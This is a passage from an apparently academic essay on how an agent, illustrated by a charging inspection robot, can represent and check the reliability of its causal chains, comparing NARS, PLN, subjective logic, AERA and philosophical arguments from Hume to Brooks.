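Splitting links has the opposite effect, and it can continue indefinitely. If a chain with reliability R is divided into n equally reliable links, each link has reliability R^(1/n), which approaches 1 as n grows. For example, if a plan that fails nine times in ten is divided into 11 equally reliable steps, each step has a reliability of about 0.81 and passes.

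Talevi follows Matteo Belenchia, whose 2021 thesis argues that a task described at a different level of detail is a different task. An electronic circuit, for instance, can be described as a set of logic gates, components or chemical reactions, and each description has its own variables and mechanisms. Talevi adds that an agent's sensors limit how detailed its description can be.

Using that limit to fix the number of links, by cutting the chain wherever the agent can observe an intermediate state, could let a chain pass more easily when the agent is no more likely to succeed. If an engineer fitted the robot with a sensor that detected the lift, the trip would again count as two links and the chain would pass more easily, even if the robot ignored the sensor. The robot would succeed more often if it used the sensor to notice a failure and try again.

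A threshold on the product is much harder to manipulate. Travel and charging contribute 0.765 whether we count them as one link or two, provided that the robot measures charging's reliability on occasions when the travel link has held. For the whole chain to hold at least 80% of the time, four equally reliable links would each need a reliability of about 0.946, and ten would each need about 0.978. The robot's chain, at 0.73, falls short of 0.80 however we divide it. That seems the right result if 0.80 was meant to express how often the robot should succeed.

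### Reaching the goal by another route

Chain reliability isn't the same as the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose the caretaker sometimes finds the robot stranded and charges it with a cable, so that its battery gets charged on 20% of the occasions when it doesn't reach the dock. The probability of a charged battery is then

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.795

while travel and charging both hold with a probability of only 0.765. A log that records only whether the battery was charged in the end would credit the robot's models with the caretaker's work.

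Over many steps, these other routes can become more important than the starting point. Imagine a series of states in which each state occurs with probability 0.9 if the previous one occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. If pₙ is the probability of the state after n steps, then

pₙ = 0.9 × pₙ₋₁ + 0.2 × (1 − pₙ₋₁) = 0.2 + 0.7 × pₙ₋₁

Changing the first state from absent to present therefore changes the state after n steps by 0.7ⁿ.

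| Steps | Final state, if the first occurred | Final state, if the first didn't occur | Difference | Every state occurs, if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

After ten steps, the final state is about equally likely whatever happened at the start. Both probabilities approach 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or 0.67.

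*Fading Foundations and the Emergence of Justification* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) examines chains of reasons, where one belief makes another probable, which makes a third probable. As such a chain gets longer, its starting point has less effect on the last belief, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg call fading foundations. In an infinite chain, the effect disappears. The justification then comes entirely from the links taken together, so they conclude that the chain needs no foundation.

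In *Grounds and limits*, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) trace a related dispute back to 1929. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something else is certain, because without a certain ground the probability could only be zero. Hans Reichenbach called this "a remnant of rationalism", and Lewis challenged him to produce an endless series of probabilities that led to a number other than zero.

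The series above does so, since it leads to 0.67. Lewis's argument looks convincing if one considers only the product 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, which shrinks to zero, but that product is the probability that every state in the series occurs. The probability of the last state also includes the cases in which an earlier state was missing and a later one came about anyway. This doesn't make endless chains a good source of confidence, because if the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the series settles at about 0.05.

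This result raises a difficulty for the definition of grounded knowledge, which requires a chain to begin with present perception. In a ten-step chain like the one above, every link has a reliability of 0.90, but what the agent perceives now barely changes what it should expect at the end, so it could plan nearly as well by flipping a coin instead of using its sensor.

The problem is less serious for the robot because its chain has only four links. But even a single link can have a high reliability when the cause has no influence on the effect. If the battery got charged on 90% of occasions whether or not the robot docked, the charging link would still score 0.90, even though docking made no difference. To detect this, the robot also needs to know how often each link's effect occurs without its cause, which neither θ nor the weakest-link measure takes into account.

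### How information is lost along a chain

Information theory has a more general result of the same kind. If I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, and X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The data processing inequality implies that if the voltage reading contains only a little information about the charge, no calculation the robot performs on the reading can add more.

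The simplest example is the binary symmetric channel, which transmits a 0 or a 1 and changes it to the other value with probability e. Suppose ten robots pass along a message about whether the dock is free, and each gets it wrong with probability 0.05. After two robots, the message is wrong if exactly one of them made a mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. After n robots, the probability that it is wrong is

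eₙ = [1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ] / 2

If the dock is free half of the time, the information that remains, in bits, is

I = 1 + eₙ log₂ eₙ + (1 − eₙ) log₂(1 − eₙ)

| Robots | Message correct | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 bits |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.55 bits |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.34 bits |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.09 bits |

The probability of ten faithful copies in a row is only 0.60, the figure from Dretske's copying argument. The message is correct slightly more often, with probability 0.67, because two mistakes cancel. This is still a poor result, since a listener who guessed would be right half of the time. Less than a tenth of the original bit is left.

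The information falls faster than the influence. Each robot multiplies the influence of the original message by 0.9, so about 0.35 of it remains after ten robots. Once the influence is small, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the influence.

The inequality applies only while no new information enters the chain. If the tenth robot can see the dock, it may learn more by looking than from everything the other nine have told it.

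### Two robots and one power supply

A second chain can make up for a weak one if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the building has two identical robots, and the inspection continues as long as at least one recharges and gets back to work. Each chain holds with probability 0.727. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.273², about 0.07, so at least one holds with probability 0.93.

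Now suppose that every charging failure is due to a power cut, and that a power cut affects both docks. This shared fault has a probability of 0.10. When there is power, each robot's other three links hold with probability 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.97, or 0.808, and the probability that at least one robot succeeds is

0.90 × [1 − (1 − 0.808)²] = 0.87

Each robot is exactly as reliable as before. The second one is just less useful.

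| Robots | Independent failures | Shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| very many | close to 1 | close to 0.90 |

Adding more robots cannot raise the second column above 0.90. A dock battery that lasted through a power cut would improve reliability more than adding a whole fleet of robots.

Pieces of evidence can also share a source of error. If two voltage sensors are wired to the same corroded terminal, both will be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct. An agent that multiplies their error rates will be far more confident than it should be.

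To find out whether two chains share a fault, an engineer has to count how often they fail together. Both robots would fail about 7 times in 100 if their failures were independent, and about 13 times in 100 with the shared power supply. Each robot's own success rate would be the same either way, so the engineer couldn't detect the difference from separate records.

### The boulder and the ducking hiker

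All these calculations assume that if one thing causes another, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. This isn't always true. In a well-known philosophical example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her to survive. But the boulder didn't cause her to survive, since without it she would have been in no danger.

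Some philosophers, including David Lewis, keep the principle and accept that the boulder was a cause of her survival. That isn't much help to an agent choosing what to do, because the agent needs to know whether bringing about the start of a chain makes the end more likely.

Numbers make the problem clearer. Say that a hiker ducks 95% of the time when a boulder comes, survives 98% of the time if she ducks, and survives 10% of the time if she doesn't. With a boulder on its way, her probability of surviving is

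0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.94

Both links would pass a threshold θ of 0.90, and the product of their reliabilities is 0.93. Yet the boulder has reduced her chance of survival from nearly 1 to 0.94.

This happens because the boulder affects her survival in two ways: it makes her duck, and it might hit her. The calculation of fading influence assumed that each state depends on the earlier ones only through the state just before it. That assumption is false here, and the d-separation test would show it, because among hikers who duck, those with a boulder coming towards them survive less often than those without one.

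The robot's own chain has this structure. A low charge causes the robot to set off for the dock, which leads to a full battery and further inspection. Every link is causal, but a low charge doesn't cause the robot to go on inspecting. It would almost certainly have gone on with a full battery, but with a low one it does so only about 74 times in 100.

This does no harm as long as the robot compares the actions open to it now. Given a low charge, setting off is far better than staying put. The danger arises if the robot merges models, as the learner that Thórisson and Talbot describe may do. If it merged its whole chain into the single model "a low charge leads to inspecting" and then reasoned backward from its top-level goal, it would adopt a low charge as a subgoal and run down its battery. Simulating the plan might reveal the mistake, but only if the robot had kept a separate model of what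 happens with a full battery.

A chain can also fail to carry causation without any hidden danger. Suppose a crate in the corridor makes the robot take the lift, and the lift gets it to the dock. The crate didn't get the robot to the dock, because without the crate it would have got there by the corridor. Each link is true, but the alternative to taking the lift is taking the corridor in the first link and staying put in the second.

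The most direct remedy is to run a randomised test on the two ends of the chain, without relying on the links in between. In the crate example, the robot would arrive about as often with the crate as without it.

### How prediction errors grow over many steps

A robot that plans its movements in detail uses far more than four links. It may predict its position a tenth of a second from now, feed that prediction back into the same model, and repeat this hundreds of times, so errors in the model accumulate.

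The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in the late 1990s for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. A simple form of the lemma applies when, for every state and action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. Its probabilities for events n steps ahead are then within nε of the true ones.

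The reasoning is the same as for the lower limit on chain reliability. Each step adds at most ε to the total error, and in the worst case none of the errors cancel. With ε = 0.01, a prediction 50 steps ahead could be wrong by as much as 0.50. The error in a plan's estimated value can be larger, because it adds up the prediction errors from every step. If the robot can earn up to one point per step, its estimate of its total over 50 steps could be wrong by as much as 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 13 points.

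These are worst cases. In the series with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, each step keeps only 0.7 of any earlier difference, including differences due to mistakes. A model that used 0.91 and 0.21 would add an error of 0.01 at each step, but its total error would never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.033. Fading is therefore an advantage here, because the faster the influence of the starting point fades, the faster old errors fade too.

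For quantities such as position, the errors can grow much faster than nε. Suppose the robot's model adds an error of up to 1 centimetre at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After n steps, the error is at most

1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ centimetres

| Factor L | Example | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | the walls guide the robot back to the middle | 10 cm |
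| 1.0 | errors simply add up | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | a wrong heading takes the robot further off course | 11.6 m |

A small mistake in the model itself can have the same effect. If a linear model like Sheikhlar's multiplied the previous position by 1.02 when the true factor was 1, it would predict that a robot parked 1 metre from the origin would be 2.7 metres from the origin after 50 steps.

In real learned models, ε itself can also grow. The model learned from states the robot had actually visited, but once its predictions drift, its inputs are states the robot has never been in and perhaps never could be, such as halfway through a wall. Its accuracy on recorded data doesn't show how well it predicts from those states, so an error rate measured one step at a time can make a long prediction look more accurate than it is.

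A common precaution is to predict only a short way ahead and then start again from a fresh observation. If the robot in the table's last row checks its position accurately every ten steps, its error stays below 16 centimetres.

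## Representing reliability inside the agent

A thermostat can reliably switch the heating on at the right temperature for thirty years without representing its own reliability. It doesn't count its successes. If the boiler breaks, it keeps its switch closed while the room gets colder, because nothing in it represents the link between the switch and a warm room.

The chain definition, on its stricter reading, requires an agent to do both. The robot's model "docking recharges the battery" is about the dock, and the 0.90 stored beside it is about the model. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) make the same distinction for brains in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*. They use "higher-order representations" for those that carry information about the agent's own representations, such as how reliable they are or where they came from. The 0.90 has to be stored where the robot's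 planner can use it, so a record in an engineer's notebook isn't enough.

### What an agent can do with metaknowledge

Suppose the robot can radio the caretaker, who reaches it in time with a cable 80 times out of 100. If the robot knows that its own trips to the dock succeed 85 times out of 100, it can compare the two plans and set off for the dock.

The robot can do better if it also keeps separate success rates for an empty corridor (0.97) and a crowded one (0.60). It can then look down the corridor first, go if it is empty, and otherwise call the caretaker. The corridor is empty two times in three, and calling the caretaker works with probability 0.80, so the robot's chance of success rises to 2/3 × 0.97 + 1/3 × 0.80, or about 0.91. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it uses little charge.

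Metaknowledge also lets the robot explain why it refused to set off. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022) lists four things a system needs to explain itself: causal knowledge, the ability to inspect and modify its own knowledge, an estimate of its confidence in each piece of that knowledge, and reasoning. People usually want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. The robot can answer that the trip works 60 times in 100 in a crowd, while the caretaker comes 80 times in 100. From this answer, the engineer can also see that clearing the corridor would change the decision.

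### A single number

An agent that stores only a causal link's success rate can't tell how far the next result should change that rate. It would store 0.90 both for a link that has worked in 9 of 10 trials and for one that has worked in 90 of 100, although the next result should change the first rate more.

AERA's scores of 0.82 and 0.89 distinguish the two links, but each score combines a link's success rate with how much it has been tested. A link with 9 successes in 10 trials scores 0.82, and so does one with 90 successes in 109. One more failure would lower the first score to 0.75 but the second only to 0.81. If the agent kept only the score, it couldn't tell which of these last two links needed more testing.

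### Frequency and confidence in NARS

NARS keeps two numbers for each statement. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines them as

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

where w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, and k is a positive constant, here 1. The frequency f is the success rate in the robot's case. The confidence c compares the evidence so far with what the system will have after k more units of it. The two links get ⟨0.90, 0.91⟩ and ⟨0.90, 0.99⟩. AERA's score is f × c, so AERA multiplies together two numbers that NARS keeps apart.

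Storing frequency and confidence separately lets an agent merge records. In Wang's example, a system that has seen nine black crows out of ten learns of another three out of four, and ends up with the frequency and confidence for twelve out of fourteen. It couldn't have done this from the frequencies 0.90 and 0.75 alone. Merging is correct only if no observation appears in both records, so when NARS detects an overlap, it keeps the record with the higher confidence instead.

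To choose between options, NARS turns the pair into one number, the expectation:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2

With no evidence, e is 0.50. If k is 2, the formula gives the same result as Laplace's rule. A larger k makes the system more cautious, and Wang calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of course notes on NARS, includes the question of when a record of n successes in n trials should rank above 19 in 20. The perfect record has the higher e once n reaches 7 if k is 1, or 16 if k is 10.

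According to the same Temple University notes, high confidence doesn't mean a frequency is close to the true probability. A hundred trips on quiet evenings give a confidence of 0.99, however badly the robot does in a crowd. Wang also gives an interval for where the frequency can be after one more trial. For 9 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 0.82 to 0.91. The range that probably contains the true rate was wider, from 0.59 to 0.98 under Laplace's assumption. Wang deliberately doesn't estimate such a range, because he thinks an open system can't assume that a true rate exists.

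### Chaining two pairs

In the 2001 version of NARS, the rule for chaining two links is

f = f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

If the links fail independently, this f is the chance that both hold, given that at least one does. It ignores the evenings when both fail, such as when the robot misses the dock and the dock is also unplugged. The robot still doesn't charge on those evenings, so the rule overestimates a plan's chance of success. The error is harmless for two links at 0.90, where the rule gives 0.82 instead of 0.81, but it is larger for two links at 0.50, where the rule gives 0.33 instead of 0.25.

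*A Brain-Inspired Sequence Learning Model based on a Logic* (2023) uses a different rule, f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂. The frequency is now the ordinary product, but each failure lowers the confidence as well as the frequency. Two links with 100 trials each give a chain with a confidence of 0.79, as if the robot had tested the chain about four times. Even unlimited testing of both links could not raise the chain's confidence above 0.81.

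The newer rule also gives a chain an expectation of 0.50 when one of its two links never works, because that link's frequency of 0 makes the chain's confidence 0. A robot that chose by expectation alone would prefer a plan with such a link to one that it knew to work 40 times in 100. The 2001 rule gives the same plan an expectation of about 0.06, if the robot has tested both links 100 times and the other link works 90% of the time.

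Neither rule asks what happens when the first link fails. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system that began as an attempt to fit ideas from NARS into probability theory, does. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, gives its standard formula for chaining A → B and B → C:

s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

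The fraction (s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B) is the probability of C when B does not occur. If the robot is docked on half of all occasions and its battery gets charged on 55% of them, the fraction is (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.90)/0.5, or 0.20, which is the caretaker's contribution from earlier. With a travel reliability of 0.85, the formula gives the correct value, 0.795.

The drawback is that the robot needs those two base rates. Goertzel argues that when they are very uncertain, the second term becomes negligible, and the product of strength and confidence is then f₁f₂c₁c₂ in both PLN and the 2001 version of NARS. His argument is heuristic. Dropping the term means assuming there is no other route to the goal, but not knowing of one is only weak evidence that none exists. With s_AB at 0.90, the error from dropping the term is at most 0.10.

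### Opinions in subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which he developed from the late 1990s, uses belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that the agent would assume without evidence. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The link with 9 successes in 10 gets (0.75, 0.08, 0.17), and the one with 90 in 100 gets (0.88, 0.10, 0.02). The estimated probability is b + a × u, where a is a base rate that the agent can set for each statement. When a is 0.50, this is Laplace's rule again. So an opinion contains the same information as a NARS pair, plus the base rate.

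Subjective logic has several ways to chain opinions, and choosing the wrong one matters. Trust discounting is for testimony. Suppose a second robot reports that its dock worked 9 times in 10, and 9 of its last 10 reports were right. In Jøsang's original version, our robot multiplies the second robot's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the reports and assigns the rest to uncertainty:

b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = 1 − b − d

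This gives (0.56, 0.06, 0.38). Belief and disbelief keep their nine-to-one ratio, as they should, because an unreliable messenger doesn't make the dock any worse.

A failed trip makes a charge less likely, so the robot should combine travel and charging by multiplication, which counts a failure of either link as disbelief. For two links that each succeeded 9 times in 10, multiplication gives a belief of 0.65, a disbelief of 0.16 and an uncertainty of 0.19. Trust discounting would count most of the robot's failed trips as uncertainty instead.

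| Format | Two links, each 9 of 10 | Two links, each 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates multiplied | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AERA's scores multiplied | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NARS, 2001 rule (f, c) | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.97 |
| NARS, newer rule (f, c) | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Multiplied opinions (b, d, u) | 0.65, 0.16, 0.19 | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 |
| Trust discounting (b, d, u) | 0.56, 0.06, 0.38 | 0.78, 0.09, 0.13 |

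Multiplying opinions preserves the most information about the robot's causal links because it keeps failures separate from lack of testing. It still assumes that the links fail independently, and no format in the table records which trials two links share.

### Uncertainty about the present situation

A robot can have a perfect model of its corridor but not know where in the corridor it is. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) represents this uncertainty by giving the agent degrees of belief in the situations it might be in. The situation calculus is a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions. In the paper's example, a robot's sensor may read 3.1 metres to the wall when the true distance is different, and the robot may move 0.8 metres when it tries to move 0.7.

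One approach treats a noisy action as a set of exact ones. The action advance(x, y) means that the robot tried to move x and actually moved y. The robot chooses x but doesn't directly control y, so after each attempt it has to consider every y that could have occurred.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that it is 3 or 4 metres from the wall. Its sensor shows the right distance 80% of the time and one metre too little otherwise. It shows 3, and the robot's belief in 3 metres rises to 0.80. The robot then tries to move one metre closer, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was:

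| Distance | How the robot could be there | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | was at 3 and moved | 0.72 |
| 3 m | was at 3 and stayed, or was at 4 and moved | 0.26 |
| 4 m | was at 4 and stayed | 0.02 |

Moving has made the robot less certain of its position. If the sensor now shows 2, the robot's belief that it is at 2 metres rises to 0.92. Stored success rates can't provide this current estimate, because they summarise past occasions.

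Eberding and Thórisson, in *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (2023), propose something similar for AERA. They attach a probabilistic model to each causal model. The causal model predicts the next state x from the previous state and a command u, and the probabilistic model predicts the uncertainty P of that state:

xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + C uₖ₋₁

Pₖ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + C P_control Cᵀ + Qₖ

F describes how the state changes over time, and C describes how commands affect it. P_control represents the noise in the command, and Q represents any other noise. For a robot moving along a line, F is 1 and P is the variance of its position. If its first reading has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and each move adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, the variance after n moves is 9 + 16n. After ten moves, the standard deviation is 13 centimetres.

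Each goal in this system has a maximum uncertainty, and the robot compares its current uncertainty with that limit to decide when to request a measurement. If docking allows a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot can make five moves before it exceeds the limit. The planner then makes the commands smaller and shorter, which reduces the noise and leaves time for more observations.

Working backward shows how precise the robot has to be at the start. Six moves before docking, it needs a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, which its sensor can't provide. Seven moves before docking, no sensor would be good enough. The backward formula that Eberding and Thórisson print reverses the forward one in this example, but not in general. In one dimension with F = 2, it can produce a negative variance for a possible state.

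The method assumes linear models, normally distributed noise, and continuous variables that the agent can measure directly. Whether the robot is docked isn't a continuous variable, so the method suits steering better than the robot's four links. At publication, OpenAERA could chain models in both directions but couldn't yet carry uncertainty through the chain.

They also assume the causal model is right until a result differs sharply from the prediction, and then look for a new model. An agent that doubts its model needs a way to represent that doubt before such a result occurs.

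### Beliefs about rival causal models

In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), the agent assigns a probability to each causal model it considers possible. After an observation, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The robot could use this for the corridor lights. Switching them off on a lit evening leaves the success rate at 0.82 if the staff model is right and raises it to 0.98 if the overloaded-circuit model is right. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.50 in each model and then succeeds ten times in a row after switching off the lights, its belief in the circuit model rises to 0.86. A failure on the first attempt would instead lower that belief from 0.50 to 0.10.

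Sometimes every model the agent considers possible gives its observation a probability of 0, so updating on that observation would mean dividing 0 by 0. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a conditional probability system, which contains a separate distribution for each set of models that the evidence might leave possible. In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. His model has no variable for people breeding snakes, so it can't explain why the number of cobras goes up. He switches to the true model and withdraws the bounty.

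The governor recovers only because Halpern and colleagues gave him the true model to fall back on. A robot that had never considered a second charging pad under the floor would have to invent a model that included one before it could recover. Halpern and colleagues also describe the fallback as an analyst's account of how the governor would react, and he needn't be aware of it, so it isn't metaknowledge in Thórisson and Talevi's sense.

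False beliefs can also last forever. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning in the belief that the sun won't rise without it. The sun always rises, so the tribe keeps the belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges models by their success records. After 10,000 mornings, the tribe's model has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9999, and every success followed an intervention. The tribe would have to skip the ritual to discover the mistake, and they believe that would be a disaster.

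In a third example, the robot believes that one of two lifts works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is better. In fact, both work 50% of the time. Whichever lift it uses, it eventually decides that the other is the better one, so it switches back and forth forever. Any single result is possible under both models, so it never rejects both. Counting how often each lift works would give about 50% for both and solve the problem, so the more elaborate representation does worse here.

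Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that knows its set of models may be incomplete. It gives each action a probability ξ of a result that it can't explain, and it puts a value v* on learning something unforeseen:

value = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × expected value under its current models

Suppose v* is 10, the robot's usual route has a value of 8 and a ξ of 0.01, and an unused tunnel has a value of 5 and a ξ of 0.30. The usual route scores higher, at 8.02 to the tunnel's 6.50. If the usual route's value drops to 5, its score falls to 5.05 and the tunnel scores higher. This fits the sensible idea that an agent should explore when its known options are poor, but both ξ and v* are guesses about things the agent has never thought of, with no obvious way to check them in advance.

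### Knowing a chain in every possible world

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has no degrees. An agent knows something if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, apply this to causal chains. An agent knows that a certain chain led to an effect if two conditions hold:

1. That chain really did lead to the effect.
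2. In every world that the agent considers possible, the chain leading to the effect has the same actions in the same order, and the agent can't tell the situations in which they occur from the real ones.

In their example, a driverless car drives to a junction and turns. A hacker then corrupts its collision avoidance system, and the car drives to another junction and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car. The agent knows this sequence of events and that the car is damaged, but it doesn't know the causal chain, because it doesn't know whether the system was already corrupted at the start. If the system was working at the start, the hack and the second turn are part of the cause. If it was already corrupted, the first turn did the damage and the hack made no difference.

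The robot faces the same problem when it finds its battery full after a night when it was docked and the caretaker had also plugged in his cable. If it doesn't know whether the dock had power, it can't tell whether the dock or the cable charged it, so it shouldn't count the night as a success for its charging link. Excluding such cases is a strength of the account, because a record of successes is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of what caused them.

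But it is too strict a standard for planning, because the agent lacks the knowledge if even one possible world has a different chain, however improbable that world is. Khan and Soutchanski also assume that actions have fixed results, that the agent notices every action and that it has no false beliefs about the world, leaving false beliefs and chance to future work. Under these assumptions, a reliability of 0.90 would reflect only what the robot hasn't checked, such as whether the dock has power. An obvious next step would be to weight the possible worlds, as Bacchus and colleagues do, and set the agent's degree of belief to the total weight of the worlds in which the chain matches.

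### The case against explicit records

Memory is hardly a problem for storing counts, but it is the strongest objection to storing a distribution over models. Two four-byte numbers for each of 10,000 models take up 80 kilobytes. There are 29,281 ways to connect five variables by causal arrows without a loop, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten, which is too many for any robot to store a probability for each. Halpern and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people keep one causal model at a time and make small changes to it. A robot could do the same and also keep a few alternatives for uncertain links.

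Another objection is false precision. A stored 0.85 looks exact even if it comes from 20 trips in one unusual month. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* concedes that the advantage of numbers is their generality, not their accuracy, and suggests that a system could use precise numbers internally and verbal labels when it communicates. Rörbeck prefers to give people the number, since "52 percent" is more informative about a coin than "probably heads". Adding a second number for the amount of evidence answers the objection better than either approach, because it shows when the 0.85 is based on few trips.

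That seems to call for a third number to measure the reliability of the second, and so on. Wang replies that the current confidence, c, already determines how confidence will change as evidence accumulates. After k more units of evidence, it will be 1/(2 − c), whatever the evidence shows, so 0.91 becomes 0.92. This stops the regress for the amount of evidence, but it doesn't address whether the trials were representative, which no function of their number can settle.

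The most radical objection came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that robots could act competently without a central model of the world, by sensing the world again whenever they needed information about it. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each connecting sensors to motors. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so it didn't need a signal from the rest of the robot that a can was there.

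Brooks was right that a lot of competent behaviour needs no stored model. Because his robots kept sensing their surroundings, they couldn't act on an outdated map, as planners can. Like the robot that a low-voltage circuit steers to its dock, they show that reliability doesn't require metaknowledge, and the chain definition doesn't require it either.

However, some decisions depend on things that no sensor can detect yet, as the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh pointed out in a reply to Brooks the same year. With its battery a third full, the robot may have to decide whether to start a two-hour inspection at the far end of the building. It can't observe whether it will make it back, because the return trip hasn't happened yet.

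The engineer who chose the voltage at which the low-voltage circuit triggers also needed to know how long the robot's trips take and how often they fail. That knowledge is in her head, so if the lift gets slower, she has to come back and change the setting, whereas a robot with its own records can start leaving earlier. She can reasonably leave such records out of the motor controller that keeps the wheels at a steady speed, because the robot would drive the same way whatever they showed.

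## Checking whether the agent's reliability estimates are right

An agent's records of its own reliability can be wrong. The robot's estimate of 0.85 for travel depends on the camera that recognises the dock, the memory that stores each result and the program that counts the results. Suppose the robot mistakes a near miss for a docking on one failed trip in three. Then it records 5 of the 15 failures in every 100 trips as successes and gives the travel link 0.90. A longer record won't correct this, because the robot judges every trip with the same camera. It could test the camera, but only with another sensor or program that might also be faulty.

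### Hume's regress

David Hume argued in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that this kind of doubt never ends and that, by the rules of logic, it should destroy every belief.

Hume sensibly advises that, because even expert mathematicians make mistakes, we should check how often our reasoning has been right before and adjust our confidence in a conclusion accordingly. The robot does this with its success counts. But checking this record also relies on the same fallible mind, so it needs a correction too, and so does that correction. Hume claims that each round reduces the original confidence, even when it supports the earlier judgment, until none remains. He didn't think anyone could live like this, since nature forces us to judge just as it forces us to breathe.

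Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its travel log is sound. Many readers have taken Hume to be multiplying, which would lower the robot's confidence from 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77. After 20 such doubts, it would be 0.10. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out that this leaves out half of the correct formula:

P(arrive) = P(arrive | sound log) × P(sound log) + P(arrive | unsound log) × P(unsound log)

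If the true rate would be 0.60 with an unsound log, the answer is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10, or about 0.83. Using only 0.85 × 0.90 assumes that a robot with an unsound log never reaches its dock.

In Peijnenburg and Atkinson's example, a belief has a probability of 0.9 if the judgment behind it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, and the same two numbers apply at every higher level. As more levels of doubt are added, the probability of the belief falls from 0.90 to 0.86 to 0.844 and settles at 5/6, or about 0.83. If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.3, and the highest judgment is as likely to be right as wrong, the probability rises from 0.55 towards 0.60. Doubts at higher levels change the probability less and less, as in their work on fading foundations.

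Millican argues in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that zero on Hume's scale means having no opinion, which is 0.50 on the modern scale. Hume's regress should then bring every belief down to 0.50. The example above stops at 0.83, so it is a counterexample to that version too.

Often a doubt gives no reason to think that an estimate is too high rather than too low. Suppose the robot's belief about its travel rate is a Beta distribution with 85 successes and 15 failures. An engineer then notices that the trips came in good weeks and bad weeks, so that 100 of them are worth only about 20 independent ones. The robot should now count its evidence as 17 successes and 3 failures:

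| | Average | 95% range for the true rate | Chance that the true rate is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the doubt | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 9% |
| after the doubt | 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 24% |

The probability of arriving on the next trip is 0.85 in both rows. The doubt still matters to an engineer who wants to confirm that the link meets a threshold θ of 0.80, because she now needs more trips to be sure. Some of Hume's defenders think he had this kind of widening margin in mind. Millican doubts it, because Hume treats probabilities as definite degrees of belief.

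A doubt should lower the estimate when there is reason to expect errors in one direction, as with the camera that counts near misses as dockings. A favourable check can raise the estimate, as Thomas Reid objected to Hume in 1785. His objection seems right, because a robot that rechecks its log and finds no mistakes has more reason to trust its 0.85 than before.

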